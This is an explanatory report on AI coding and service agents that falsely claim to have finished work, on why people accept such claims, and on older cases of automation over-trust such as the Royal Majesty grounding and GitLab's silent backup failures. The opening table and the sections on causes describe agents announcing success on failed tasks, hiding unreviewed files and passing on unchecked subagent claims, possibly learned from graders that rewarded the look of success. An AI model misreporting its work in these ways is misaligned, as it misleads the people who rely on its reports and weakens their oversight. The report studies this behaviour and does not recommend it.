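|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases in real coding sessions | SWE-chat sessions, within a set of 8,600 sessions | Blatant or seriously harmful misstatement of success | 1.8% |
| Tang and colleagues | 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected | Agent misreported its own work | 22.58% |
| Yang and colleagues | 435 work reports | At least one unfaithful claim | 37.24% |
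| Advani, tau2-bench | 1,730 failed tasks | Agent announced success | 35.6% |
| Advani, AppWorld | 1,879 failed tasks with a recorded status | Agent recorded success | 75.8% |
| Yin and colleagues | Altered runs that the agent declared finished | Task had failed | 54–85%, by agent |
| Smyth and colleagues | 774 reviews with an unopened file | Report hid or denied the gap | 80.4% |

The 2% and the 37% both come from SWE-chat, so most of the difference must come from what the researchers counted. A miscounted list makes a report unfaithful in the 37% figure, but it falls far short of the standard for a severe case. An agent's reports can easily contain frequent small errors and rare disastrous ones.

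The 80% figure excludes every run in which the agent opened all the files. Across all 1,140 runs in OverclaimBench, 55% produced misleading reports. That is still higher than the rate in real sessions, as expected given that the researchers deliberately made the tasks long and tedious.

AI companies also measure this behaviour in their system cards, the documents they publish with new models to describe how they tested them and what they found. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the forms of misaligned behaviour in coding traffic. Both companies therefore treat false reports as a known fault, but they use different labels, and comparing their scores would require knowing what each is a share of.

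### Two shares that are easy to confuse

Figures such as Advani's 35.6% measure how often a failed task ends in a claim of success. Someone who has just received a success report wants to know how likely it is to be false, which is a different rate. Both rates can be calculated from the tau2-bench results.

The agents attempted 9,876 tasks. They succeeded in 8,146 and failed in 1,730, and in 616 of the failures they announced success. The share of failures reported as success is

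616 / 1,730 = 35.6%

Now suppose that the agents also reported success every time they succeeded. There would then be 8,146 + 616 = 8,762 success reports, and the share of success reports that are false is

616 / 8,762 = 7.0%

In another 361 failures, the closing message was ambiguous. If all of these counted as success reports, the share of success reports that were false would rise to 10.7%. A customer would thus have been right to believe a success report about nine times in ten, even though the agents reported success in more than a third of their failures.

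The two shares are linked by how often the agent fails in the first place. If *f* is the share of tasks that fail and *s* is the share of failures reported as success, then, on the same assumption, the share of success reports that are false is

*f* × *s* / (*f* × *s* + 1 − *f*)

If *s* stays at 35.6%, only 0.7% of an agent's success reports are false when it fails at 2% of its tasks, but 26% are false when it fails at half of them. People who give an agent harder work should therefore expect its success reports to become less reliable, even if it misreports the same share of its failures.

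OverclaimBench can't provide exactly the same figure, but its counts set a minimum. Agents falsely claimed a complete review in 409 runs and opened every file in 366. Even if the reports from all 366 of those runs truthfully claimed a complete review, 409 of the 775 claims, or more than half, would be false.

The second share is the relevant one for deciding whether a check is worth the time. If the shop owner has 200 hours of work at stake and a restore test catches 90% of faults, a 7% chance of a seriously wrong report means the test would save her 12.6 hours on average. The 7% comes from simulated customer service, so she can't treat it as the real chance for backups, but it suggests that a guess in the low single digits isn't alarmist.

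### What is known about servers and backups

Little of this evidence comes from live infrastructure work. Most of the logged sessions concern writing software, and the tests of customer service, personal apps and browsing all took place in controlled environments. In OverclaimBench's Terraform task, an agent reviews configuration files without changing any servers. The closest real examples are individual cases in SWE-chat, such as the migration with the missing indexes and the service whose old version was still running. Tang and colleagues also describe agents that reported uploads and deployments as successful when the developer's next message showed they weren't.

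False reports might be less common in infrastructure work, because many commands that change a server either take effect or return a plain error. In AppWorld, agents hid their failures least often on Amazon tasks (65.2%), which involve placing orders and making payments, and most often on Spotify tasks (94.5%), which mostly involve reading information. Advani suggests that a failure is harder to hide when the task requires a concrete change.

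In the phone-company part of tau2-bench, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently, agents reported success in only 3% of failures, compared with 45% for the airline and 47% for the shop. Independent checking may discourage false reports, but the comparison includes only one environment that allowed it, with only 15 false reports, and Advani doesn't claim to have shown the cause.

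However, existing methods are most likely to undercount false reports about backups and alerts. Researchers who study logs can count a false report only if a user objects or the records show that it was false. When a backup fails at 02:00, hours after the session has ended, the logs they study contain neither an objection nor a record of the failure. The lack of measured failures is therefore no reason to check backups and alerts less.

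### Why agents write false reports

The causes are much less certain than the errors themselves. Tang and colleagues used an AI judge to assign causes from the conversation logs, but it couldn't determine one in 48% of the misreporting cases. Researchers have proposed three main explanations besides honest misreading of a result.

One possible explanation is that training rewards the appearance of success. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can't distinguish a finished job from one that only looks finished, a confident report earns the same reward as real work and takes far less effort. Smyth and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. The grader may have accepted convincing summaries of unfinished work, so agents learned to write them. Or the training tasks may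 have been easy enough that agents always did the work they reported, so training never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. OverclaimBench doesn't test either possibility.

The most direct evidence that training can produce false claims of success comes from OpenAI. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI can inspect its own training, which makes this explanation somewhat more credible, but it is one company's diagnosis of one model. Yang and colleagues cite a related result from Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict the responses of software tools. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. This shows that training can produce unfounded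 assurances, though in a model that predicts tool responses rather than reporting on its own work.

OpenAI responded to the o3 problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding models for admitting failure. When its later GPT-5.6 models left reviews incomplete in OverclaimBench, they still hid or denied this in 93.6% of cases. Perhaps what the models learned from impossible tasks didn't carry over to tedious ones.

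The explanation also implies that false claims should become more common as work gets harder, because they save more effort. Smyth and colleagues cite findings by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that cheating is concentrated on its hardest tasks. In AppWorld, however, the share of failures that agents reported as successes fell from 88.2% on the easiest tasks to 70.1% on the hardest. The two results aren't directly comparable, since AppWorld's figures cover only failures and come from older models, but they leave the prediction in doubt.

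A second proposed cause is a bias towards acting. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 bug reports about faults that had already been fixed. The agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases, some even after recognising that the fault had gone. Telling them to reproduce the fault first didn't help. Adding that they could stop if there was nothing to fix raised GPT-5.4 mini's share of correct decisions from 60.5% to 88.5%. But this instruction also made agents more likely to leave a half-finished repair incomplete.

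This is good evidence that agents act as if success requires a change, and that wording affects their behavior. It's only indirect evidence about their reports, because Gloaguen and colleagues measured changes to the program, not what the agents said about them. An agent may accurately describe a needless change.

The third explanation is that the main agent, which writes the final report, may repeat unchecked claims from subagents, the additional agents it starts to handle parts of a job. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its system card for Claude Opus 5, according to Smyth and colleagues. A claim can also become more certain when the main agent repeats it. In one SWE-chat case, an agent investigating silent audio received a subagent's assessment that one component might not be getting any sound. The agent's final report stated as fact that the component carried no audio, although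 nothing it had observed isolated that component as the cause.

Smyth and colleagues tested the effect of subagents in a separate experiment with six models and 1,200 runs. Half the runs required the agent to delegate, and half forbade it. Delegation helped the agents cover more files. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose for the Claude models and stayed at or near 100% for the GPT models. Relaying subagents' claims may therefore increase misreporting for some models, but it can't be the main cause, because agents that do all the work themselves also misreport it.

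## Why people accept a completion report without checking

A false completion report does harm only once a person accepts it. In the most detailed experiment on the subject, most of the people who missed a fault had checked the work, but their checks couldn't have revealed that fault. Interviews give some support to the more obvious explanation, that people don't check.

### An experiment with hidden faults

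Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, first interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had acted on its output without looking closely. The users described checking less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry or when the AI had done well so far. Some did this deliberately, while others realized they had done it only when something went wrong. One discovered that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist. Interviews can't show how often people miss faults and never find out, so the researchers then planted faults.

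The results cover 36 people who could program in Python. Each did six short tasks, such as merging overlapping class times or adding up members' charges, with a coding agent that wrote code directly into the file. The code was correct in two tasks. In two more, it had a silent defect, which broke a written requirement but passed the automatic checks. In the other two, the fault was visible because the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem.

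Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Their work had to pass automatic checks before they could submit it, but the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee a correct program. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the result met every requirement.

The silent-defect tasks produced 71 usable results, and participants found and repaired the defect in 28 of them (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they repaired the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, which fits with stopping to read or think.

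Experience with agents made no difference. People who often delegated work to them caught no more defects than people who seldom did.

The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 participants caught the defect in the charges task, but only one of 12 caught the defect in the class-times task, where the program merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended. The tasks were also laboratory exercises, and one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort.

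### Checks that could not have revealed the fault

In the charges task, the program had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version also ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, and a test with a cancelled charge would not, because the program handled those correctly. A test with one charge and an equal refund would expose the fault, since the total should be zero.

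Dissanayake and colleagues reconstructed what each participant did from messages, test runs and edits. The 43 misses ended in five different ways:

| What the participant did | Misses |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required automatic checks | 6 |
| Added a general check, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its work | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
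| Produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but didn't manage to repair it | 4 |

In 28 of the 43 misses, the person did more than the instructions required and still had no evidence of the fault. Telling them to check the work would have changed little, because they thought they already had.

The same thing could easily happen with the shop's misplaced backup key. Running the backup script again is a general check, and a trial restore on the shop's own server tests a plausible risk but not the one that matters. An owner who did both would have made a real effort and have some reason to feel confident, but would still lose her orders if the disk failed.

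Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first three tasks. They then saw how their solutions had done, and resolved 18 of 35 in the next three. They added a check of their own about 91% of the time in both rounds. The clearest gain was in recognising the fault, which rose from 31% of tasks to 54%. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and one participant said the first results had made them suspect a trap. Average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, so people got better at checking but not much better at judging whether a check had worked.

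Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a little more informative. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. "Did I check this more carefully than I usually do?" may therefore be a better question than "Am I sure?" But participants gave the ratings after finishing each task, and finding a defect could have made them feel more thorough.

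### The short effect of a visible failure

Overall, seeing an agent fail visibly did not make participants more cautious. They resolved about two in five silent defects, whether they encountered them before or after a visible failure.

Timing may matter, however. Participants resolved the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success may have been enough to restore their trust.

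Both groups were very small, with 12 people in the first and six in the second. The tasks also differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that. In the second group, the silent defect always came last in its set of three, so tiredness could have contributed. The 50% is also not far above the 39% participants managed before seeing a visible failure in that round, so the finding depends mostly on the low score of six people. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive, which seems right.

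If the effect is real, it is a problem for infrastructure, where the most important faults are seldom obvious. An owner might go months without a failure that would make her check the next report more carefully.

### Checking the agent's own account

Many tools let users review an agent's work through a trace, a running account of its steps with explanations and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people can find errors using traces. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a program in which an agent operates a web browser while the user can watch, change its plan or take over.

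In the first study, participants gave the agent ordinary errands. The result was wrong in one of the nine completed attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to compare the prices of aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant read this and believed it, but the cart held only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of the three got the right answer.

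The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished job: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. Each design was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer most often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. But a sensible series of steps can still include one that went wrong, and an overview tends to hide that step.

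In the third study, the researchers compared the original display with a new one built around the list of requirements, which marked the ones the agent had met and linked to the evidence. Participants spotted wrong answers somewhat faster with the new version, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new version and 73% with the old, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new version and 3.6 with the old. The estimate of this difference in confidence is imprecise, and the true effect could be close to zero.

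The researchers filled in the marks by hand from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. The new display therefore made the agent's claims easier to read but no more reliable, so a person still has to look in the cart to know how many items it holds.

### Several routes to acceptance

People accept reports for different reasons, often more than one at a time. Experiments support some of these reasons, while the evidence for others comes from interviews.

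**Fluent and specific wording.** The best experimental evidence concerns explanations of code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) had 86 Python programmers each judge ten assertions, which are lines of code that test a program's result and raise an error if it is wrong. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as chance. They were about equally confident in both cases.

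Some assertions came with plain-English explanations, but these didn't improve accuracy overall. Inaccurate or incomplete explanations raised average confidence from 3.99 out of 5, with no explanation, to 4.25, and led to lower accuracy than good explanations did. Because the researchers decided which assertions got which explanations, this is fairly strong evidence that plausible text can make people more confident without making them better informed.

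However, explaining one line of code is different from reporting that work is complete, and the experiment didn't test whether specific details make a report more convincing. They might, since "All 225 tests passed" sounds like careful work. But that statement can be true even if the agent then sends the code to the wrong place. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper with no new experiment, cites research in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

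**Some people treat a plan or a passed test as proof that the work is done.** The evidence for this comes mainly from interviews. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Several judged the finished work by the plan they had agreed with the agent, assuming the agent had followed it. One looked at the plan and the end result and didn't care what happened in between.

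Many developers also treated a passed test as a guarantee. That is reasonable if the test covers what matters, and the developers said that how much a pass means depends on the quality of the tests. But some relied on agents to write the tests. The experiment by Kaufman and colleagues suggests that people would often fail to notice a faulty test, so a pass may add less assurance than it seems to.

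The experiments add some support. In *Looks Fine to Me*, one participant ran the available tests, saw them pass and assumed the solution was correct, despite the warning in the instructions. But participants ran only the required checks in just six of the 71 silent-defect tasks, so blind faith in a pass was not the usual reason they missed a defect. The comments about a "reasonable" process in the Microsoft studies also fit this route, but those studies didn't isolate its effect.

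**Checking takes effort.** Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that agents produce a lot of code, and that it is harder to read than code the developers write themselves. They also said they have to review it again after every correction, because the agent may have changed something else. Many coped by skimming file names, summaries and the agent's reasons, looking for signs of trouble.

Evidence beyond interviews also suggests that effort affects whether people rely on AI. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research showing that people rely on an AI recommendation less when checking it takes less mental effort than doing the task themselves. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly tried an AI tool for reviewing scientific literature said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking. People who expected to save more time tended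 to be more willing to do so, though the link was modest (a rank correlation of 0.30). This is only a correlation between self-reports, and nobody observed whether people would actually skip the check.

**Some people lack the skill to check.** *Looks Fine to Me* found that beginners in Python resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. This is a correlation too, because the researchers couldn't assign people to a level of skill, and there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The interviews are consistent with it. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit". The developer had little basis for judging it.

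A shop owner who asks an agent to set up backups because she doesn't know how to do it herself would learn almost nothing from reading the script. But she can recognise her own orders, so she would learn more from looking at a restored copy of the database.

Mitchell and colleagues also fear that long use of AI weakens the skills people need to oversee it. *Looks Fine to Me* found that frequent users of agents did no better or worse than other participants, which doesn't support this fear or the hope that people learn to check just by using agents more. The experiment had only 36 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

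**Repeated success.** Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 people, one of whom described checking an AI's work at first, then stopping once it seemed to be doing a good job. The drop in detection after one correct task is weak evidence of the same pattern. Older experiments on automated systems provide much better evidence that a good record makes people monitor less.

Relying more on a system that has proved reliable is often sensible, but users count the failures they never noticed as successes. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, the 73 users read short scenarios of agent failures and generally expected the most serious kinds to be the hardest to notice, so the failures users miss could be the serious ones. Reports of actions the agent never took were among the kinds rated both serious and hard to notice. Such reports made up 679 of the 6,623 complaints on Reddit (10.3%).

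The users also reported easily noticed kinds of failure more often than other kinds. Those failures may really be more common, or people may not know about the others. People also don't always recall the failures they have experienced. When the researchers asked for an example at the start, only about half the participants described a specific failure by an agent. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, but 13 of the 16 people who later read a scenario about it said they had experienced it. A user's belief that an agent has never failed them is therefore weak evidence that it is reliable, especially for work whose failures stay hidden.

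Survey respondents who had experienced a failure rated it less serious than others did and were more willing to keep delegating. They may have learned that the problem was manageable, or they may have seen only mild cases. The survey measured opinions about scenarios, so it can't show which explanation is right or how many false reports people catch.

**Time pressure.** The evidence that time pressure makes people skip checks comes only from interviews. One user told Dissanayake and colleagues that being rushed made them "more mindless", and a participant in the experiment accepted code because working it out themselves would have taken too long. Both accounts are plausible, but none of these experiments compared people with different amounts of time. The third Microsoft study asked participants to spend about five minutes on each task, whichever interface they used.

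### When skipping a check makes sense

Dhanorkar and colleagues call the developers' methods "necessary adaptations" to systems that produce more than anyone can read, so it would be unfair to treat all of this as carelessness. At first, one of the researchers saw the methods as risky shortcuts and another saw them as ways of coping. They settled on describing them as imperfect but necessary shortcuts.

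Some of the developers adjusted how carefully they checked to suit the job. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

Too much checking also has drawbacks. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that relying on AI too little can do as much harm as relying on it too much, and that some people hesitate to accept a model's predictions even when the model is far more accurate than humans.

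In the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment, participants missed a silent defect in 43 of 214 usable results. If all the other tasks ended with correct code, participants handed over good work 80% of the time, so a confidence rating of 4 out of 5 was not obviously unreasonable. But they were nearly as confident about the defects they missed as about the ones they repaired, so their confidence gave them almost no help in deciding which work to check again.

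Accepting a report therefore doesn't prove over-trust, even if the report turns out to be wrong. However, *The Decision to Verify* cites several studies that define over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI predictions. Under that definition, someone who sensibly accepts a reliable agent's work on a scratch server is over-relying on it the one time it fails, while someone who stakes a business on an untested backup is not if the backup happens to work.

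A better approach is to treat a person's beliefs and actions separately. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) does this in a simulation where each user can do a task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked or check it first. The model records how reliable a user believes the AI to be separately from how often the user accepts unchecked work, and it gives more weight to unchecked work where errors would be severe. A simulation can't show how real people behave, but the same separation would be useful in studying them.

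If real people skip checks as a sensible way to save effort, they should check more when a loss would be large or when the agent often fails at that kind of work. Someone who gives the backups and the scratch server the same quick glance is probably not weighing effort against risk. None of the experiments here tested this directly, because none varied how much harm a mistake would do.

It would also help to ask people what they think they know before they learn the outcome. Suppose two shop owners each accept a report that backups are running, and neither has tried to restore one. The first says, "I haven't tested these yet, so I'm keeping my old copies until I do." The second says, "The script finished without an error, so the backups work," and deletes her old copies. Only the second treats the error-free run as proof that she can restore her backups.

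## The same failure in ships, clinics and unattended backup jobs

Long before AI agents wrote completion reports, ship's officers, doctors and system administrators relied on automated outputs without checking further. Investigators and experimenters have established in some detail what these people saw, what else they could have checked, and why they didn't.

### The Royal Majesty

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traces the voyage almost hour by hour in its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

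The cable to the GPS antenna came loose within about an hour of the ship leaving port. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from heading and speed without correcting for drift from wind and current. It chirped for one second and displayed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters on its own screen, in the chart room behind the main console. The officers knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they hadn't noticed them, and the error lasted more than 34 hours.

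The main console showed nothing unusual because the autopilot wasn't programmed to read the marker that flagged the position data as invalid. Its manufacturer hadn't expected a device identified as GPS to send estimated positions. The electronic map therefore showed the ship within 200 metres of its planned track while the wind and sea pushed it steadily west.

The officers checked the ship's position every hour by plotting it on a chart, as the captain required, but they took the position from the GPS, so the chart was bound to agree with the map. An alarm also compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate. After the cable failed, both positions were estimates based on the same compass and speed readings, so they matched and the alarm did not sound.

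The bridge also had a Loran-C receiver, which uses radio stations on land to find the ship's position. It showed the correct position when the ship grounded, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 and that the two positions were only about a mile apart. That is hard to believe, because the buoy he passed at about 19:20 was probably 15 miles from the one he took it for. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems. The depth alarm didn't help because someone had left it at zero, its harbour setting. At the usual three metres, it might have warned the crew up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

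The master's position was most like that of someone reading a completion report. He repeatedly asked his officers whether they had seen the buoys marking the shipping lane. The chief officer said he had detected the first one on radar and passed it, but didn't mention that glare had kept him from confirming which buoy it was. The second officer said he had seen the next buoy when he hadn't. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had missed it. Lookouts told him about unexpected lights and then about blue and white water ahead. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing. The master looked at the chart and the map, found they agreed with what his officers had told him, and left the bridge about 15 minutes before the ship hit the shoal.

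Nobody used the Loran-C, because the GPS had worked well for more than three years and its earlier failures had been easy to notice. When it lost its signal, the map usually jumped about and the alarm sounded, so the officers had some reason to think they would notice a bad GPS position. They came to rely on an alarm meant as a backup as their main way of knowing that the system worked, and they stopped looking at the system itself. The NTSB calls this primary/backup inversion, a term from Wiener and Curry's work on aircraft automation.

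The NTSB faulted the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge system and the international standards for both, as well as the officers. For example, the installer had never connected the GPS receiver to a loud external alarm, although the receiver had a switch for one.

### Complacency in the laboratory

One crew might have been unusually careless, but *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports a similar lapse in experiments. Forty people used a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while a program monitored the gauges and corrected faults. The program missed some faults, which the participants had to catch themselves.

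*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a 24-person experiment of this design in more detail. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For one group, the program caught the same number in every block, 14 for some people and nine for others. For another group, it alternated between 14 and nine from block to block. When the program missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had moved off the centre of its gauge.

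The group with changing reliability soon caught more than 80% of the faults that the program missed, while the group with constant reliability caught far fewer. Within the constant group, people whose program missed seven faults in every block did about as well as people whose program missed two, although the subgroups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. Constant reliability seems to have made people stop looking for faults, even when the reliability was poor.

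The researchers had warned everyone that the program wasn't completely reliable and that they had to watch for its mistakes. They had also told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel, so some neglect of the gauges was to be expected. But both groups received the same instructions, so those instructions can't explain the difference between them.

During the last 20 minutes, the program caught no faults. The constant-reliability group improved but still didn't catch up with the other group. Complacency in these experiments depended on having other work to do. Parasuraman and colleagues found that participants who only had to watch the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the program's reliability changed.

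### Wrong advice in clinics

Clinical decision aids are programs that suggest a diagnosis, mark a suspicious area on a scan or warn that two drugs interact. Goddard and colleagues reviewed research on automation bias among users of such systems in 2012. According to Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, the review showed that relying too heavily on automated advice may lead people to adopt incorrect judgements.

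Suppose a prescribing program checks for dangerous combinations of drugs. If it gives a mistaken warning, a doctor might cancel a drug the patient needs, which researchers call an error of commission. If it fails to warn about a dangerous combination, the doctor might prescribe it, which is an error of omission. In both cases the doctor could have caught the mistake by checking a drug reference book and the patient's notes.

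But a doctor who looked up every prescription would gain little from the program. Doctors are also usually short of time, and according to Okumura, research on automated advice shows that people skip independent checks especially often when they have a lot on their minds. This resembles the laboratory finding, in that the evidence is close at hand but other work competes for the attention needed to use it.

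Errors of omission are more relevant to backups. A doctor who sees no warning and a shop owner who receives no failure message both treat the lack of an alert as evidence that nothing is wrong. It is evidence only if the program would have alerted them to a problem.

### GitLab's empty storage bucket

On 31 January 2017, GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, discovered it had been treating silence this way. No AI agents were involved. An engineer trying to repair the standby copy of the database emptied the data folder on the main server by mistake and stopped within a second or two, but about 300 GB was already gone. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes the team's search for a backup.

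The standard method was a daily export of the database to Amazon's online storage. The team opened the storage bucket and found it empty. The export program, pg_dump, came from PostgreSQL 9.2, but the database ran on version 9.6. GitLab's software normally chose the right version by checking the database's data folder, but the export ran on a server without that folder, so the software defaulted to 9.2. pg_dump detected the mismatch, reported an error and stopped.

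GitLab had set up email alerts for this kind of failure. The scheduler sent one each time, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the authentication it required, under a standard called DMARC. To the staff, failed backups therefore looked the same as successful ones.

Listing the contents of the bucket would have exposed the problem in seconds, but nobody had the job of checking. GitLab says there was no regular testing because no one was responsible for it.

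GitLab had three other procedures that might have supplied a copy:

| Procedure | Condition on the night |
|---|---|
| Snapshots of whole disks by Azure, the cloud provider | Running for file servers, but never switched on for the database servers |
| Replication to a standby server | Already broken, and the standby's data wiped during the repair |
| Daily snapshots for refreshing the test environment | Working as intended |

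GitLab hadn't switched on the Azure snapshots partly because it assumed, without checking, that its other backups were sufficient. Replication was mainly meant to keep the site running if a server failed, and it gave no protection once both copies were gone.

Snapshots made for testing saved most of GitLab's data, although retellings sometimes say that all of its backups failed. The snapshots weren't designed for disaster recovery, and the latest scheduled one was almost 24 hours old. By luck, an engineer had made an extra one about six hours before the deletion, to prepare for an unrelated experiment. Copying the data back took around 18 hours because the test environment used slow disks. GitLab still lost the database changes made after the extra snapshot, including an estimated 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

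GitLab afterwards put the status of its exports on a public web page. Previously, a gap of any length had produced no visible sign. When GitLab published the postmortem, the page showed that the newest export was three days old, because the team had suspended the job while rebuilding its standby servers.

### Twenty hours without a Time Machine backup

A smaller case from January 2026 involved Time Machine, the backup program built into Macs. The Eclectic Light Company's *How Time Machine backups can fail silently* describes how a security product its author had installed blocked the external disk that held the backups. The disk's three volumes still appeared in the list of available locations, so nothing looked wrong until the author tried to open them the next day.

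Time Machine, which normally made a backup every hour, went almost 20 hours without one and gave no warning. The computer was off for about nine of those hours. Each hour, Time Machine recorded in the system log that it was skipping the backup because it couldn't find a disk. It then made a snapshot on the Mac's own drive, which would be no help if that drive failed.

The author later ran a utility that summarises the log. It printed "No error messages found", even though the log contained tens of thousands of errors from the period. The summary also listed the intervals between backups, which were mostly close to 60 minutes, but one was 1,197.7 minutes. A reader who knew that the backups should be hourly could have spotted the failure from that interval, unless they skipped to the last line.

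The Eclectic Light Company suggests that Time Machine gives no warning because many people use it on laptops, which are often away from their backup disks. If so, the silence is reasonable for laptops but causes trouble on desktops. This is one person's experience on one machine, so it can't show how often such failures happen. It does show that the absence of an error message may depend more on the program that looks for errors than on the state of the backups.

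### Why training and a second person don't solve it

Experience didn't protect the Royal Majesty. The master had been at sea for 32 years, and the chief officer had spent 30 of the previous 36 months on the ship's bridge. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. It concluded that practice doesn't remove complacency and that training or instructions don't prevent automation bias.

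The review explains both problems largely in terms of attention. People have more to watch than they can manage, so they watch less closely whatever seems to be working. This is usually sensible and usually does no harm, so people mostly learn from experience that their checks find nothing and that they can safely skip them. The officers had three years of this experience with their GPS, and GitLab's staff had a similar experience every day that no failure notice arrived.

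Training still has some value. The NTSB noted that the second officer had learned the system by watching others and using it in routine conditions, so he probably had very little practice in recognising a malfunction. It recommended formal training for all the cruise line's watch officers in how the equipment worked. But the officers already knew what "DR" meant, so at least part of the problem was that they weren't looking at the receiver's status.

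Adding a second person may not solve the problem. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews on simulated flight tasks were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation failed to announce, and just as likely to follow wrong instructions that other instruments contradicted. Training about automation bias made people follow fewer wrong instructions, but it didn't reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. This is discouraging for backups, where unannounced failures do the most damage.

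The Royal Majesty case suggests a reason. Three officers and the master monitored the voyage, but they all relied on positions from one receiver. A fifth person reading the same map would have changed nothing. The lookouts had independent evidence because they were watching the sea, but the officer who received their reports trusted the map more. A second person is likely to help only if they look at something different and somebody acts on what they find.

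### How an agent differs from an autopilot

The backup cases apply most directly to AI agents. When an agent sets up nightly backups and its session ends, it usually leaves behind an ordinary scheduled job like GitLab's. That job can fail in all the same ways, however capable the agent was.

The monitoring experiments are less similar to over-trust in completion reports. Participants had ten seconds to spot each fault while steering a simulated aircraft, but someone who receives a report can spend an afternoon on it. Momentary lapses of attention matter less here than the decision to accept the report as sufficient evidence, and the ship's master who asked about the buoys is a better example of that decision.

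An agent also writes an account of its own work, while an autopilot only displays readings. Okumura argues that fluent explanations make a language model's advice seem more credible, and that models give advice on many subjects in the same voice. People who cannot check advice in a particular field therefore have little basis for judging it. The experiment by Kaufman and colleagues supports the point about explanations, because poor explanations of code raised programmers' confidence.

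The account may also leave out doubts that the model would express in another setting. Okumura gave four recent models six business scenarios in which two things were correlated but the evidence didn't show that one caused the other. When the prompts had an academic framing, the models pointed this out in 92% to 100% of their answers, depending on the model. When the prompts asked for practical advice, they did so in 7% to 18%. Only one in 200 answers included the warning when the practical prompts asked for concrete recommendations or supporting reasons.

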